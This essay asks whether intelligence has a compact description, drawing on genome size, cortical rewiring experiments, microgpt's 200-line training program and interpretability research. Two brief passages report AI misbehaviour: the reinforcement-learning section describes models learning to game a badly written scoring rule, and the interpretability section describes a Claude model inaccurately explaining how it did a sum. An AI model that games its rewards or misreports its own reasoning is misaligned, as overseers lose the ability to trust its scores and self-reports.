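A genome does nothing until a living cell reads it, so the cell has the same role as the programming language in a calculation of description length. Leaving out the cell makes the recipe for a brain look shorter than it is. But a worm's egg contains much of the same basic machinery as a human egg, so this machinery probably holds little information specific to human brains.

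*Constructive connectomics* describes the brain's growth as a kind of decompression. As cells divide, they form a family tree, and the pattern of descent produces gradients of gene activity across the growing tissue. Nerve fibres can follow these gradients, so the genome doesn't have to specify each fibre's route.

A child's experience adds information that was never in the egg, so a short genome is evidence that a brain able to learn has a short recipe, but not that an adult mind does. *Lost in translation* argues that because genetic information is so limited, much of the brain's functional architecture must differ from person to person.

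Even 125 million bits is not simple, since it is about 1,400 times the length of the AlphaZero outline. A genome could use that space for one elegant learning procedure and a lot of fine-tuning, or for 1,400 unrelated procedures, each as long as the outline. Nielsen hopes for a much more compact core, but acknowledges that his calculation does not establish one.

### How a small genome can specify useful wiring

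The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Recording whether each possible pair of neurons is connected would take 302², or about 91,000, bits. The worm's genome can hold about 200 million, so it could specify every connection individually. The human genome is only about 30 times as large, and Zador argues that it is too small to list the brain's connections and must instead contain rules for growing them. For example, the single rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size.

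A grid would not be much use to a newborn animal. Spiders can hunt at birth, and colts can walk within hours. Different deer mouse species dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. If he is right, the rules must be compact but still produce particular skills.

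Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, showed in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) that artificial networks can meet both requirements. They began with a network that reads handwritten digits and gave each of its units a ten-digit binary label, loosely inspired by the molecules through which growing neurons recognise each other. A much smaller "genomic" network takes the labels of two units and calculates how strongly they should be connected. Repeating this for every pair produces the large network.

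Training alternates between the two. The large network trains on digits for a while, and the small one learns to reproduce the resulting weights. The large network then starts again from this imperfect copy. The small networks, one for each layer and another for a set of extra settings, have 1,973 adjustable numbers between them, compared with 636,010 in the large one. After 500 rounds, a large network built from them classified 94 per cent of new digits correctly without any training of its own, compared with about 98 per cent for full training and 10 per cent for guessing. With only 613 numbers, accuracy was 79 per cent. Accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights, so the arrangement of the weights mattered as well as their overall mix of values.

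The method also worked on colour photographs, where a 92-fold reduction gave 76 per cent accuracy before practice, compared with 89 per cent from full training. In one video game, performance stayed nearly perfect after a reduction of about 3,500-fold. The compressed networks started from a higher level but then improved at the usual rate. Compression also did not always extract something general. Wiring compressed from the photographs helped a network learn to read house numbers, but wiring from the handwritten digits slightly slowed a network learning to recognise clothes.

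Shuvaev and colleagues do not present this as a realistic model of development or evolution. In their procedure, what the large network learns feeds straight back into its "genome", whereas animals do not pass on what they learn in this way. The reductions are also far smaller than the 600,000-fold reduction a human genome would have to achieve. The experiments show that useful wiring can have a much shorter description than a list of its connections. They are weaker evidence for elegant primitives, because 1,973 numbers found by training are not a readable principle.

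Zador treats built-in wiring and learning as complementary. For example, when young rats first explore an open space, certain cells in the hippocampus, a brain region, start to respond to particular places. The tendency to form this map of places is innate, but each rat has to learn what the map contains. Zador also suggests that a small genome favours generic rules, because it has no room for separate rules for every task.

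### One procedure for the whole cortex?

Repeating a circuit saves space in the genome. In 1978 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the neocortex is built this way. The neocortex, the folded outer sheet of a mammal's brain, is heavily involved in human perception, planning and language. Most of it has six layers, with columns of connected cells running through them. Mountcastle suggested that every part performs the same basic operation, and that an area's connections determine whether it deals with sight or sound. If he was right, the cortex has something like the symmetry that simplifies physics.

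If Mountcastle is right, cortex that normally handles sound should be able to learn to handle sight. Mriganka Sur's group at MIT tested this in ferrets. Signals from the eyes and ears normally reach the cortex through separate relays in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. In newborn ferrets, the researchers removed the usual input to the auditory relay and got nerve fibres from the eye to grow into it. This sent visual signals to the auditory cortex through its usual relay, without directly altering the cortex.

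Cells in normal visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle, and cells with similar preferences lie together in an orderly map. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur found such groups of cells in the rewired auditory cortex. The sideways connections there also came to resemble those of visual cortex, although Sur told MIT News that the rewired cortex had "less graceful organization". The auditory relay kept its normal arrangement of cells, as *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex* points out, so the new input did not reshape everything it reached.

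Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000), in *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*, tested whether the animals experienced these signals as sights or as sounds by rewiring only one side of the brain. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains the test. The researchers trained ferrets to go left when the intact side received a light signal and right when they heard a sound. They then showed a light to the rewired side. A ferret that experienced the light as a sound would have gone right, but the ferrets went left.

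The ferrets still responded to light after the researchers destroyed the ordinary visual relay on the rewired side. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets largely lost the ability to detect light on that side but could still detect sounds. They had therefore been using the auditory cortex to detect light. The tests measured only very basic vision, so they don't show how well the ferrets could see with it.

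### The 2023 reappraisal

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, doubt that the auditory cortex took on a new function. They would accept this only if the cortex received a new input, carried out a new computation, and used both to guide behaviour. The ferrets had a new input, and the map of edge angles looks like a new computation. But the animals only had to notice a light, which does not require such a map. Makin and Krakauer therefore think the auditory cortex may just have applied a general signal-detecting ability to a different kind of signal.

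The two areas were also similar to begin with. In both, signals from the thalamus arrive in the fourth layer, excitatory circuits amplify them, and inhibition from neighbouring cells modulates the result. Sur's group had suggested that the primary sensory areas perform "similar, stereotypical operations" whatever the sense. Nobody knows what would have happened if the visual signals had gone to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, which lacks these features.

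This is a strong objection to the idea that any piece of cortex can learn any job, but a much weaker one to Mountcastle's proposal. If auditory cortex can process visual signals because it already works the same way as visual cortex, then at least the sensory areas share a procedure. The experiments cannot show whether the same procedure also produces plans or sentences.

Evidence from people points to similar limits. Babies who have a stroke around birth often have lifelong disabilities, although a fully flexible young cortex should be able to reassign the lost functions. However, strokes can also destroy connecting fibres, so a healthy area might never receive the signals it would need to learn from. Some of these children do develop normal language, with activity in areas of the right hemisphere that mirror the usual ones on the left, but Makin and Krakauer point out that these areas already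 contribute to language in most people.

Blind people's visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille, and in one experiment disrupting it with magnetic pulses doubled their reading errors. According to Makin and Krakauer, however, later research found such activity mostly in higher visual areas, which may respond to touch or sound in sighted people too. The pulses can also affect distant parts of the brain. So blindness may strengthen connections that everyone has rather than give the visual cortex an entirely new function.

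### The case for many mechanisms

Minsky thought the brain's hundreds of different regions pointed to many separate mechanisms. As further evidence for this view, Nielsen mentions that people in all known cultures have music, dance, swear words, pronouns and verbs. He adds that brain damage and scans link many abilities to particular areas, which are in much the same place in everyone. But a common learning procedure could produce some of these regularities, since all children have similar bodies and problems to solve, and the main nerve pathways lead to the same places in every brain.

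Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who compared the mind to a Swiss army knife, rely heavily on a card puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, you must turn over D and 7, but fewer than a quarter of people usually get this right. When the rule is instead that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and the cards show beer, cola, 25 and 16, most people correctly choose beer and 16, although the logic is the same.

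Cosmides and Tooby conclude that evolution gave people a special mechanism for catching cheats. Other psychologists think people learn general ways of reasoning about permission from a lifetime of dealing with rules. The puzzle is good evidence that human reasoning depends on its subject, which we would not expect if people used a single all-purpose logic, but it cannot show whether evolution or experience is the cause.

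Biologists can now count the brain's parts in far more detail than Minsky could. Zizhen Yao and colleagues (2023) grouped about four million mouse brain cells by which genes were active and found 5,322 clusters. Kimberly Siletti and colleagues (2023) did the same for more than three million nuclei from human brain cells and found 461 clusters, which they divided into 3,313 subclusters. Wiring maps show similar variety. The complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, published in 2024, has 139,255 neurons of more than 8,000 types and over 50 million connections. A map of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, published in 2025, has more than 200,000 cells and 523 million connections.

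These large counts don't measure the number of mechanisms. Yao's team also sorted the same mouse cells into 34 broad classes, so the count could be 34 or 5,322 depending on how finely one divides them. Several cell types may also be parts of one circuit, just as a radio contains many kinds of component. The location of the variety matters more for the question of simplicity. Both groups found a great variety of neurons in the older parts of the brain, such as the midbrain and hindbrain. The cortex has a more limited set of types, many of which recur across areas in different proportions.

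### Evidence from other animals

Salamon and colleagues look for evidence in evolution. If intelligence follows from simple principles, evolution should be able to make an animal smarter by adding more copies of existing brain structures, whereas if it is a collection of special tricks, every gain requires new tricks. They compare the second case to a phone book, since no simple edit to the first half of the Manhattan directory would produce the numbers in the second half. Brain size correlates with ability among humans, among rats and across species, which they count as evidence for simplicity.

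Later research has supported this link but complicated it. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) combined studies of more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and test scores, so volume accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in scores. Brain size is a better predictor across species. Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) tested self-control in 36 species and found that absolute brain size best predicted performance.

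An elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a human's, but its cortex has roughly 6 billion neurons compared with our 16 billion. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) found that large parrots and crows have as many neurons in the forebrain as some monkeys with much larger brains. The number of neurons in the cortex, or in the corresponding part of a bird's brain, may therefore be a better guide to intelligence than brain weight, which fits the idea of adding copies of a useful circuit.

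It also fits Zador's view that human brains use no fundamentally new principles compared with mouse brains. The basic organisation of the neocortex is about 100 million years old, while modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago. So the last step to human intelligence may have been fairly simple, but it started from a mouse-like brain that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve and may not be simple.

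Complex learning also evolved separately in crows, parrots, elephants, primates, and octopuses and their relatives. Salamon and colleagues infer that it evolves relatively easily in animals that already have a simple nervous system, but that the nervous system itself might have been very unlikely to evolve. People would find one in their evolutionary past however unlikely it was, because creatures without nervous systems don't ask such questions.

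Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues (2025) strengthened the case for separate origins by comparing the developing brains of chicks, mice and geckos. Birds and mammals have similar circuits for processing sights and sounds, but these circuits form at different stages of development and in different regions, so the similarity probably evolved twice. This suggests that only a few designs work well, or that some are especially easy for evolution to reach. Such designs may still need long descriptions. For example, octopuses and vertebrates independently evolved camera-like eyes, which have a lens, an iris, a retina and many other specialised parts.

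Salamon and colleagues also report evidence for the toolbox view. People often handle abstract ideas by turning them into pictures or spatial analogies, which reuses abilities that evolved for vision and navigation. This suggests that specific abilities evolve more easily than a general ability to think.

### A simple learner beside an intricate innate system

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about neuroscience, thinks the evidence for simplicity and the evidence for variety come from different parts of the brain. In his *Foom & Doom* essays (2025), he argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet, and that the human cortex uses it. He divides the brain into a learning system and a steering system. The learning system, which includes the cortex and the cerebellum, makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. It produces nothing useful at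 first and acquires its skills during life. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has many innate circuits for things like hunger, pain, fear and social instincts, and it determines which goals the learning system pursues.

This division would explain how the cortex could be fairly uniform while the brain as a whole contains thousands of cell types, because much of the variety would belong to the steering system. It would also explain how a colt can walk within hours of birth, since the colt could rely on older circuits while its cortex was still learning. The genome would need to specify only one compact learning procedure and could use much of the remaining space for drives and reflexes.

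Zador's examples are harder to fit into Byrnes's account. Byrnes counts the hippocampus as part of the learning system, yet young rats form a map of places on their first trip outside the nest. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first see them, and humans and other primates have a particular area of cortex for recognising faces. Byrnes can answer that a system that learns from scratch may still have an innate layout, and that older circuits may direct a newborn's eyes towards faces so that the cortex gets the right examples. These answers are plausible, but each one makes innate design a larger part of the explanation.

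How much this matters depends on what the innate design has to specify. One well-known map divides each half of the human cortex into 180 areas. If each area had ten settings, such as how fast it learns, and each setting took ten bits, the total would be 18,000 bits, much less than the AlphaZero outline. If each area instead needed 100,000 bits of detailed wiring rules, the total would be 18 million. Both figures would fit easily into the genome, but only the smaller one would suit a theory with a few elegant primitives. Makin and Krakauer's stroke cases, in which language moves to areas that already process it, suggest that the differences between areas matter, but they don't show how many bits are needed to specify those differences.

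Another objection is that the learner may depend on the steering system for more than its goals. A child who found voices and faces uninteresting would receive very different data from the same surroundings, so the steering system helps determine what the cortex learns from. Engineers might replace these innate interests with a training set and a much simpler objective. In that case, intelligence would not require the brain's intricate steering system, though being human would. Nobody can yet test this on the brain's own learning procedure, because nobody has managed to write it down.

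## Short training programs and complicated trained networks

Nobody has written down the brain's learning procedure, but the one that trains language models is known, and it is short. A language model is a neural network that predicts text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) is a complete program, in 200 lines of Python, that trains a tiny language model and then uses it to write. It needs no extra software, so none of the important mathematics is hidden in someone else's code. Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, considers this the full algorithmic content of such a model and writes that "everything else is just efficiency".

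An earlier version of microGPT had 243 lines. *The Illustrated MicroGPT*, a guide to the code, quotes Karpathy's explanation that a simpler way of calculating gradients removed the extra lines. A working program gives only an upper limit on description length, and Karpathy lowered this one by 18 per cent by thinking about the program for longer.

### How the program learns to write names

The training data is a list of about 32,000 first names. The program gives each letter a number and adds a 27th symbol to mark the start and end of a name. The network learns only to predict the next symbol from the ones before it. For "emma" it makes five predictions, one for each letter and one for the end of the name.

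Each symbol has a list of 16 weights, and so does each position in a name. The network adds the two lists, which gives it 16 numbers for the current symbol and its place. Next comes attention, the step that brings in information from earlier symbols. The network multiplies its 16 numbers by three grids of weights to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The query represents the kind of information that would help at the current position, the key represents the kind available there, and the value is the information itself. The network then compares the current query with the key at every position t so far:

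score(t) = q · kₜ / √d,

where d is the length of the lists. Each position receives a share of the attention proportional to e^score(t), and the network adds up the values in those proportions.

Karpathy imagines a network that has reached the second m of "emma" and needs information about recent vowels. Suppose the e scores 2, while the start symbol and both m's score 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 7.4 for the e and 1 for each of the others, so the e gets 7.4/10.4, or 71 per cent, of the attention, and the other three positions get about 10 per cent each. In microgpt, four sets of weights do this in parallel, each with lists of four numbers.

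Two further layers expand the result from 16 numbers to 64, replace the negative ones with zero and reduce the list to 16 again. A last grid of weights converts these into 27 scores, which the same exponential formula turns into probabilities. The error is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the symbol that comes next. It is 2.3 when p is 10 per cent and 1.6 when p is 20 per cent. An untrained network assigns all 27 symbols about the same probability, so its error is about 3.3.

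To improve, the program needs each weight's gradient, the rate at which the error changes as that weight rises. The program records every addition and multiplication, then works backwards from the error, multiplying the rates of change along each path and adding the results. Karpathy's example is L = a × b + a, with a = 2 and b = 3. Raising a by 0.001 adds 0.003 through the product and 0.001 directly, so L rises by 0.004 and the gradient is 4.

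An update rule called Adam then changes every weight θ by

Δθ = −η m / (√v + ε).

Here m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The step size η starts at 0.01 and falls to zero by the end of training. Dividing by √v stops weights with steep gradients from moving much further than the others. On the first step, after a correction for the lack of earlier gradients, m equals the gradient and √v equals its size, so nearly every weight moves up or down by 0.01.

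The program runs 1,000 training steps, one name per step, in about a minute on a laptop. By then the error is about 2.37, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among eleven equally likely symbols. To write a name, the program picks a symbol at random according to the network's probabilities, feeds it back into the network and repeats until it picks the end symbol. The results include "kamon", "karai" and "vialan".

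The finished network has 4,192 weights, which take up about 268,000 bits at Python's usual 64 bits per number, but training added far less information than that. The method of Finzi and colleagues gives a rough upper limit by adding up how much worse the network predicted during training than at the end. A thousand six-letter names involve 7,000 predictions. Even if the error had stayed at 3.3 until the last step, the excess would have been 1.3 bits per prediction, or about 9,400 bits in all. That is about two bits per weight, and the rest of each weight is left over from its random starting value.

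### Nielsen's thousand lines

In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen doubted that a program of up to a thousand lines could ever implement artificial intelligence. Karpathy's program microgpt is a fifth of that length. It only produces names, but he says none of the changes between microgpt and ChatGPT alters the core algorithm or the overall layout.

Nielsen also doubted that an easily described neural network would be enough for intelligence. The layout of microgpt's network takes about five numbers to describe: the length of its lists, the length of the longest name it can handle, and the numbers of attention sets, layers and symbols. A large model's layout needs a few more. Nielsen's doubt therefore looks mistaken if a description only has to cover the layout. But nobody has an easy description of a capable network that includes its weights.

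He expected that AI would need many simple, powerful ideas, and microgpt supports this view. Karpathy recommends studying the code in six versions. The first just counts which letter follows which, and the later ones add a small network, automatic gradients, attention, several sets of attention and layers, and finally Adam. Researchers found these ideas separately, over decades. Backpropagation, the method of calculating gradients, became popular in 1986, Adam dates from 2014, and the transformer, the type of network microgpt uses, dates from 2017. The program is very short, but its primitives are not especially elegant. Nobody has derived them all from one principle, and some settings, such as 0.85 and 0.99 for Adam's two averages and 0.08 for the spread of the starting weights, seem to have been chosen because they work.

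### What the short program leaves out

Large models learn from text divided into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. Karpathy gives rough figures for large models. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes an intermediate model that one person trained in 43 hours on eight rented chips. It scored 0.384 on a set of language tests, while GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, scored 0.257. The operation counts below assume the usual six operations per weight per token, except in the last row.

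| | Weights | Training text | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| microgpt | 4,192 | 1,000 names | about 2 × 10^8 |
| Vergnes's model | 3.8 billion | 65 billion tokens | about 1.5 × 10^21 |
| Large commercial models | hundreds of billions | trillions of tokens | under 10^26 for most Claude models of 2026 |

A program that regenerated Vergnes's weights would need the training text as well as the code. At four letters per token and one bit per letter, 65 billion tokens contain about 260 billion bits. Karpathy's 200 lines contain some 72,000 bits if a line averages 45 characters, so the text is more than three million times as long. The network cannot have stored all of the text, because its weights, at 16 bits each, can hold only about 62 billion bits. But even a small fraction of the text would be far longer than the program.

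Preparing the data also takes most of the work. In *PenGPT*, Greydanus (2026) trained small transformers to write by hand and to draw, and estimates that 80 per cent of the effort went into data, 15 per cent into speed and 5 per cent into architecture. Only ten symbols (eight directions, pen down and pen up) and one setting were specific to pen strokes. For the handwriting, Greydanus turned scanned letters, diaries and research collections into strokes, checked each word and discarded at least half of them, which left 495,590 words by 1,255 people. The model can continue in a stranger's handwriting after seeing one to three words. So the same short learning program works for names, essays and handwriting, as long as somebody prepares suitable data.

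A network trained to predict text continues documents, so developers must train it further to turn it into an assistant. They first train it on selected conversations, which requires no new algorithm. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes Claude.

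The algorithm for reinforcement learning can be short too, but it needs environments, which consist of tasks and rules for scoring them. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, Anthropic uses thousands of these environments, and a carelessly written scoring rule in even one of them can teach a model to pursue points in ways nobody wanted. If each environment took just 100 lines to write, a thousand of them would be a hundred times Nielsen's limit. Some of this material is more like a syllabus than an algorithm, but it still has to be supplied.

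The rest is engineering. Large models train on thousands of chips for months, using rounded numbers to save time and memory. The best settings depend on the size of the network and the data, and Karpathy notes that one wrong detail can waste millions of dollars. The software that coordinates the training is much longer than microgpt, but most of it is there to do the same calculations faster.

### Does this count as a simple algorithm for intelligence?

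The large models can learn about and reach goals in a wide range of situations, whatever else they lack. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures them by the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that they complete half the time. In March 2025 such tasks took a skilled person about an hour, and by November 2026 they took as much as 27 hours. An AI system also settled the old question about the Navier–Stokes equations.

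Microgpt is much more practical than exhaustive search or Hutter's AIXI. It learns something useful in a minute, and enlarging it produces capable systems with an amount of computation that companies can afford. This matters because someone who thinks intelligence is complicated might object to the phrase "just efficiency" on the grounds that efficiency is the whole difficulty. Exhaustive search plays perfect chess and lacks only efficiency, and AIXI could be dismissed for the same reason. Salamon and colleagues asked for principles that yield efficient algorithms, and a transformer's learning program comes closer to that than anything else whose code people can read.

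The human text is a more serious problem. The people who wrote it had already used their intelligence to describe the world, explain their reasons and correct one another. A program that learns from their work might be simpler than one that had to discover everything for itself. Children also learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the words that a large model needs, so the brain's learning procedure must either be better or start with more built in. Reinforcement learning reduces the dependence on human text, because the model can find solutions that nobody wrote down, but it usually starts from a network already trained on a great deal of that text.

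The success of language models is strong evidence that a short learning program can produce intelligence when it has a rich supply of data, but much weaker evidence that it could do so in a world without books. Whether Nielsen was right to doubt that a thousand lines would be enough therefore depends on whether the data counts towards the length. His doubt now looks too pessimistic if only the core algorithm counts, but he was right if the data counts too, because the total is then millions of times longer than a thousand lines.

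### Sutton's simple methods for complicated minds

Richard Sutton, who helped develop reinforcement learning, expected this combination of short programs and complicated results. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that take advantage of more computation eventually win by a large margin. Researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This helped at first, but progress eventually stalled, and the breakthrough came from search and learning instead. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because researchers had preferred the approach that lost.

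Sutton argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. He says they should build in only the methods by which a system can discover that complexity for itself. CodeSOTA's commentary on the essay gives learning algorithms and search as examples of what to build in, and spatial reasoning and the knowledge that hidden objects still exist as examples of what to leave out.

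Sutton agrees with Minsky about the contents of minds and with Domingos about how to produce them. His evidence supports his advice about methods much better than his claim about contents. Researchers could not write down what an expert knows, but they might have failed because they were looking for the wrong kind of description. People can ride bicycles without being able to state the rule they use to balance, and that rule may still be short. Researchers can check whether a trained network has a short description, because they can measure everything inside it.

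### What researchers found inside trained networks

The clearest case of a simple mechanism comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular addition. In modular addition, numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. The network first memorised its training examples and only later learned a method that worked for sums outside the training set. The researchers worked out this method from the network's weights and activity, then removed parts of the calculation to confirm that the network depended on them.

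The network treats numbers as angles. On the clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150 degrees. The network has the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them by the rule

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

with a similar rule for the sine. For 9 + 5 the cosine is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the sine is 0.87, which together give an angle of 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. Each possible answer then gets a score equal to the cosine of its distance from this angle. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours score 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. The network therefore repeats the calculation at several speeds. If each hour also counts as 150 degrees and the two scores are added, the right answer scores 2, its neighbours score 0, and no wrong answer scores more than 1.

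Training produced this trigonometry without anyone programming it. It is far shorter than a table of every sum, so a trained network can contain elegant primitives. However, modular addition already has a short exact rule, and the network had nothing else to learn.

Ordinary language models do arithmetic in a messier way. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, traced answers to individual units by changing their activity and observing the effect. Many of the units followed a simple rule of thumb, such as responding when the answer would fall in a certain range or leave a certain remainder when divided by some number. In an invented example, 47 + 38, one unit might favour every answer from 80 to 89 and another every answer that ends in 5. Together they favour 85, the only number that fits both rules. The model gets the right answer when enough of these overlapping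 rules agree, and no single unit or formula produces it.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported something similar on a larger scale in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They replaced parts of a Claude model with a substitute whose units were easier to interpret, drew diagrams of how these units affected one another, and tested the diagrams by suppressing units in the original model. When the model added two numbers, one path estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described carrying the one, as taught in school. Other diagrams showed the model choosing a rhyme before writing the line that ended with it, or identifying a city's state before naming the state's capital. The diagrams left out much of what happens in the model, and each covered only one prompt.

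These results seem to support Sutton, but later work weakens the contrast with the clock method. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found that several language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a version of that method. Some of the apparent rules of thumb might therefore be parts of a more regular mechanism that researchers were viewing one unit at a time. It isn't clear how much of the calculation this explains, and the models still make mistakes that an exact method would avoid.

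Another possibility is that networks are harder to read than they need to be. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes networks trained with most of their weights forced to zero. The parts responsible for simple tasks became much smaller, and people could follow them step by step, but the sparse networks needed more computation to reach the same level of ability. This suggests that some of the complexity in ordinary networks comes from squeezing many mechanisms into the same weights, and would disappear if each mechanism had its own weights. Even then, the number of mechanisms might be enormous.

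### A small core of reasoning

Karpathy describes a network's weights as its knowledge. Much of that knowledge, such as the names of minor footballers, seems unnecessary for intelligence. In 2025 he proposed that a relatively small "cognitive core" might keep the ability to reason and look up facts as needed. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designed a well-known set of visual puzzles for testing machines, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. By this definition, a system could have many skills but little intelligence if it needed huge amounts of practice to acquire them.

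If they are right, Sutton's irredeemable complexity may lie mostly in what a mind knows, and the part that does the thinking may have a much shorter description. That part would be a new candidate for simplicity, because it would belong to the trained network and not to the program that trained it.

Reinforcement learning provides some evidence for such a separation. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, leaves it with an average error called the pretraining loss. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost identical losses of about 0.904 on OpenAI's code. Yet GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's index of general ability, while o1, which had much more training in reasoning, scored 142.5. The extra training greatly improved what the model could do, while its ability to predict text stayed roughly the same.

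There is also evidence that small models benefit from knowing less. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports large gains from better selection of the training text in experiments with small networks. Patel and Han explain that a small network has little capacity, so its trainers must choose its text carefully, while a large one can absorb a lot of poor material without much harm. This fits the idea that useless facts compete with useful abilities for space.

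The opposing view is that knowledge and reasoning are too closely connected to separate. To diagnose a patient, a doctor has to notice which of a hundred details matter, and that skill consists largely of knowing medicine. Looking something up also requires knowing enough to decide what to look for. In the arithmetic studies, the rules of thumb that produced an answer were neither pure facts nor a general method of reasoning. Prediction and reasoning also improve together. GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than GPT-4o and scored 137, compared with GPT-4o's 127. As the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell, the models could complete more tasks without writing out intermediate steps.

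Both sides can accept these figures, because they show that two kinds of training each raise ability but don't show where in the network that ability lies. To test for a core directly, researchers could remove as much factual knowledge as possible from a capable model, give it a library, and measure how well it learns an unfamiliar subject. If it learned almost as well as before, the case for a core would be much stronger.

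A core could be small by the standards of current models and still not be simple. A billion weights at eight bits each take up eight billion bits, more than the six billion in the whole human genome. Such a core would take little compute to run, but its description would be far too long to fit on a page unless the weights followed a few rules, as the clock network's do.

### One better idea, or many small ones?

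In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that the growth in models' capabilities over the previous few years had come mainly from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that were the most capable of their time. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that in many cases they used far fewer (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest models may have used more than 10^26, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

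If better algorithms matter more than bigger computers, somebody might be closing in on the compact theory that McCarthy hoped for. That depends on whether most of the algorithmic progress came from a single discovery, which would support the comparison with Newton, or from a long series of small improvements, as in the history of the car engine.

Patel and Han tried to separate the contributions of data and models to training efficiency. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text, then trained small models using different combinations of the two. At a budget of 10^19 operations, progress in data made training 12 times as efficient, or about 51 per cent a year, while progress in models made it 3.7 times as efficient, or about 24 per cent a year. The two gains were largely independent. The data gains came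 from larger collections of web pages and better filtering. The improvements to models included new update rules, new ways of representing position, and better starting weights. If ten equally valuable changes had produced the 3.7-fold gain, each would have made training only 14 per cent more efficient.

This looks like many small ideas, and most of the gain came from outside the learning program. The data improved more than the learning program did, or the soil more than the seed in Domingos's comparison with farming. A better filter for web pages counts as algorithmic progress if the term covers any increase in ability per operation, but it reveals little about the principles of intelligence.

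However, the experiment used only 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26, and some ideas become valuable only in large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A design that activates only part of the network for each token might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. Patel and Han agree that the main value of work on models may have been to make very large training runs possible by preventing failures such as exploding or vanishing gradients. Even so, they describe a whole collection of such fixes.

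The best candidate for a single big idea is to have a model write out a long chain of reasoning and use reinforcement learning to reward chains that end in a correct answer. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, thinks this probably sped up AI progress. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) observes that progress at OpenAI became about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared, and that Anthropic's progress did the same about a year later. Many people attribute the later change to AI systems that help write code, but nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer, suspects that the same idea simply reached Anthropic later, in which case one simple idea roughly doubled the pace of progress at both companies.

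That would be an impressive result for a simple idea, but it would not replace the others. The reasoning models still used transformers, gradients and huge amounts of text, and they also needed the thousands of environments to train in. Like attention or Adam, the idea is one powerful addition to a growing list, although its effect seems to have been larger than most.

The way companies look for improvements also suggests a long list. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes progress in software as a matter of trying ideas and using computers to test which ones work. In the model he uses, progress is proportional to

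(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

Doubling the labour alone makes progress about 46 per cent faster, while doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress. If researchers could derive good learning programs from a few principles, they would depend much less on experiments, just as an engineer who knows Newton's laws doesn't need to find a sound bridge design by trial and error.

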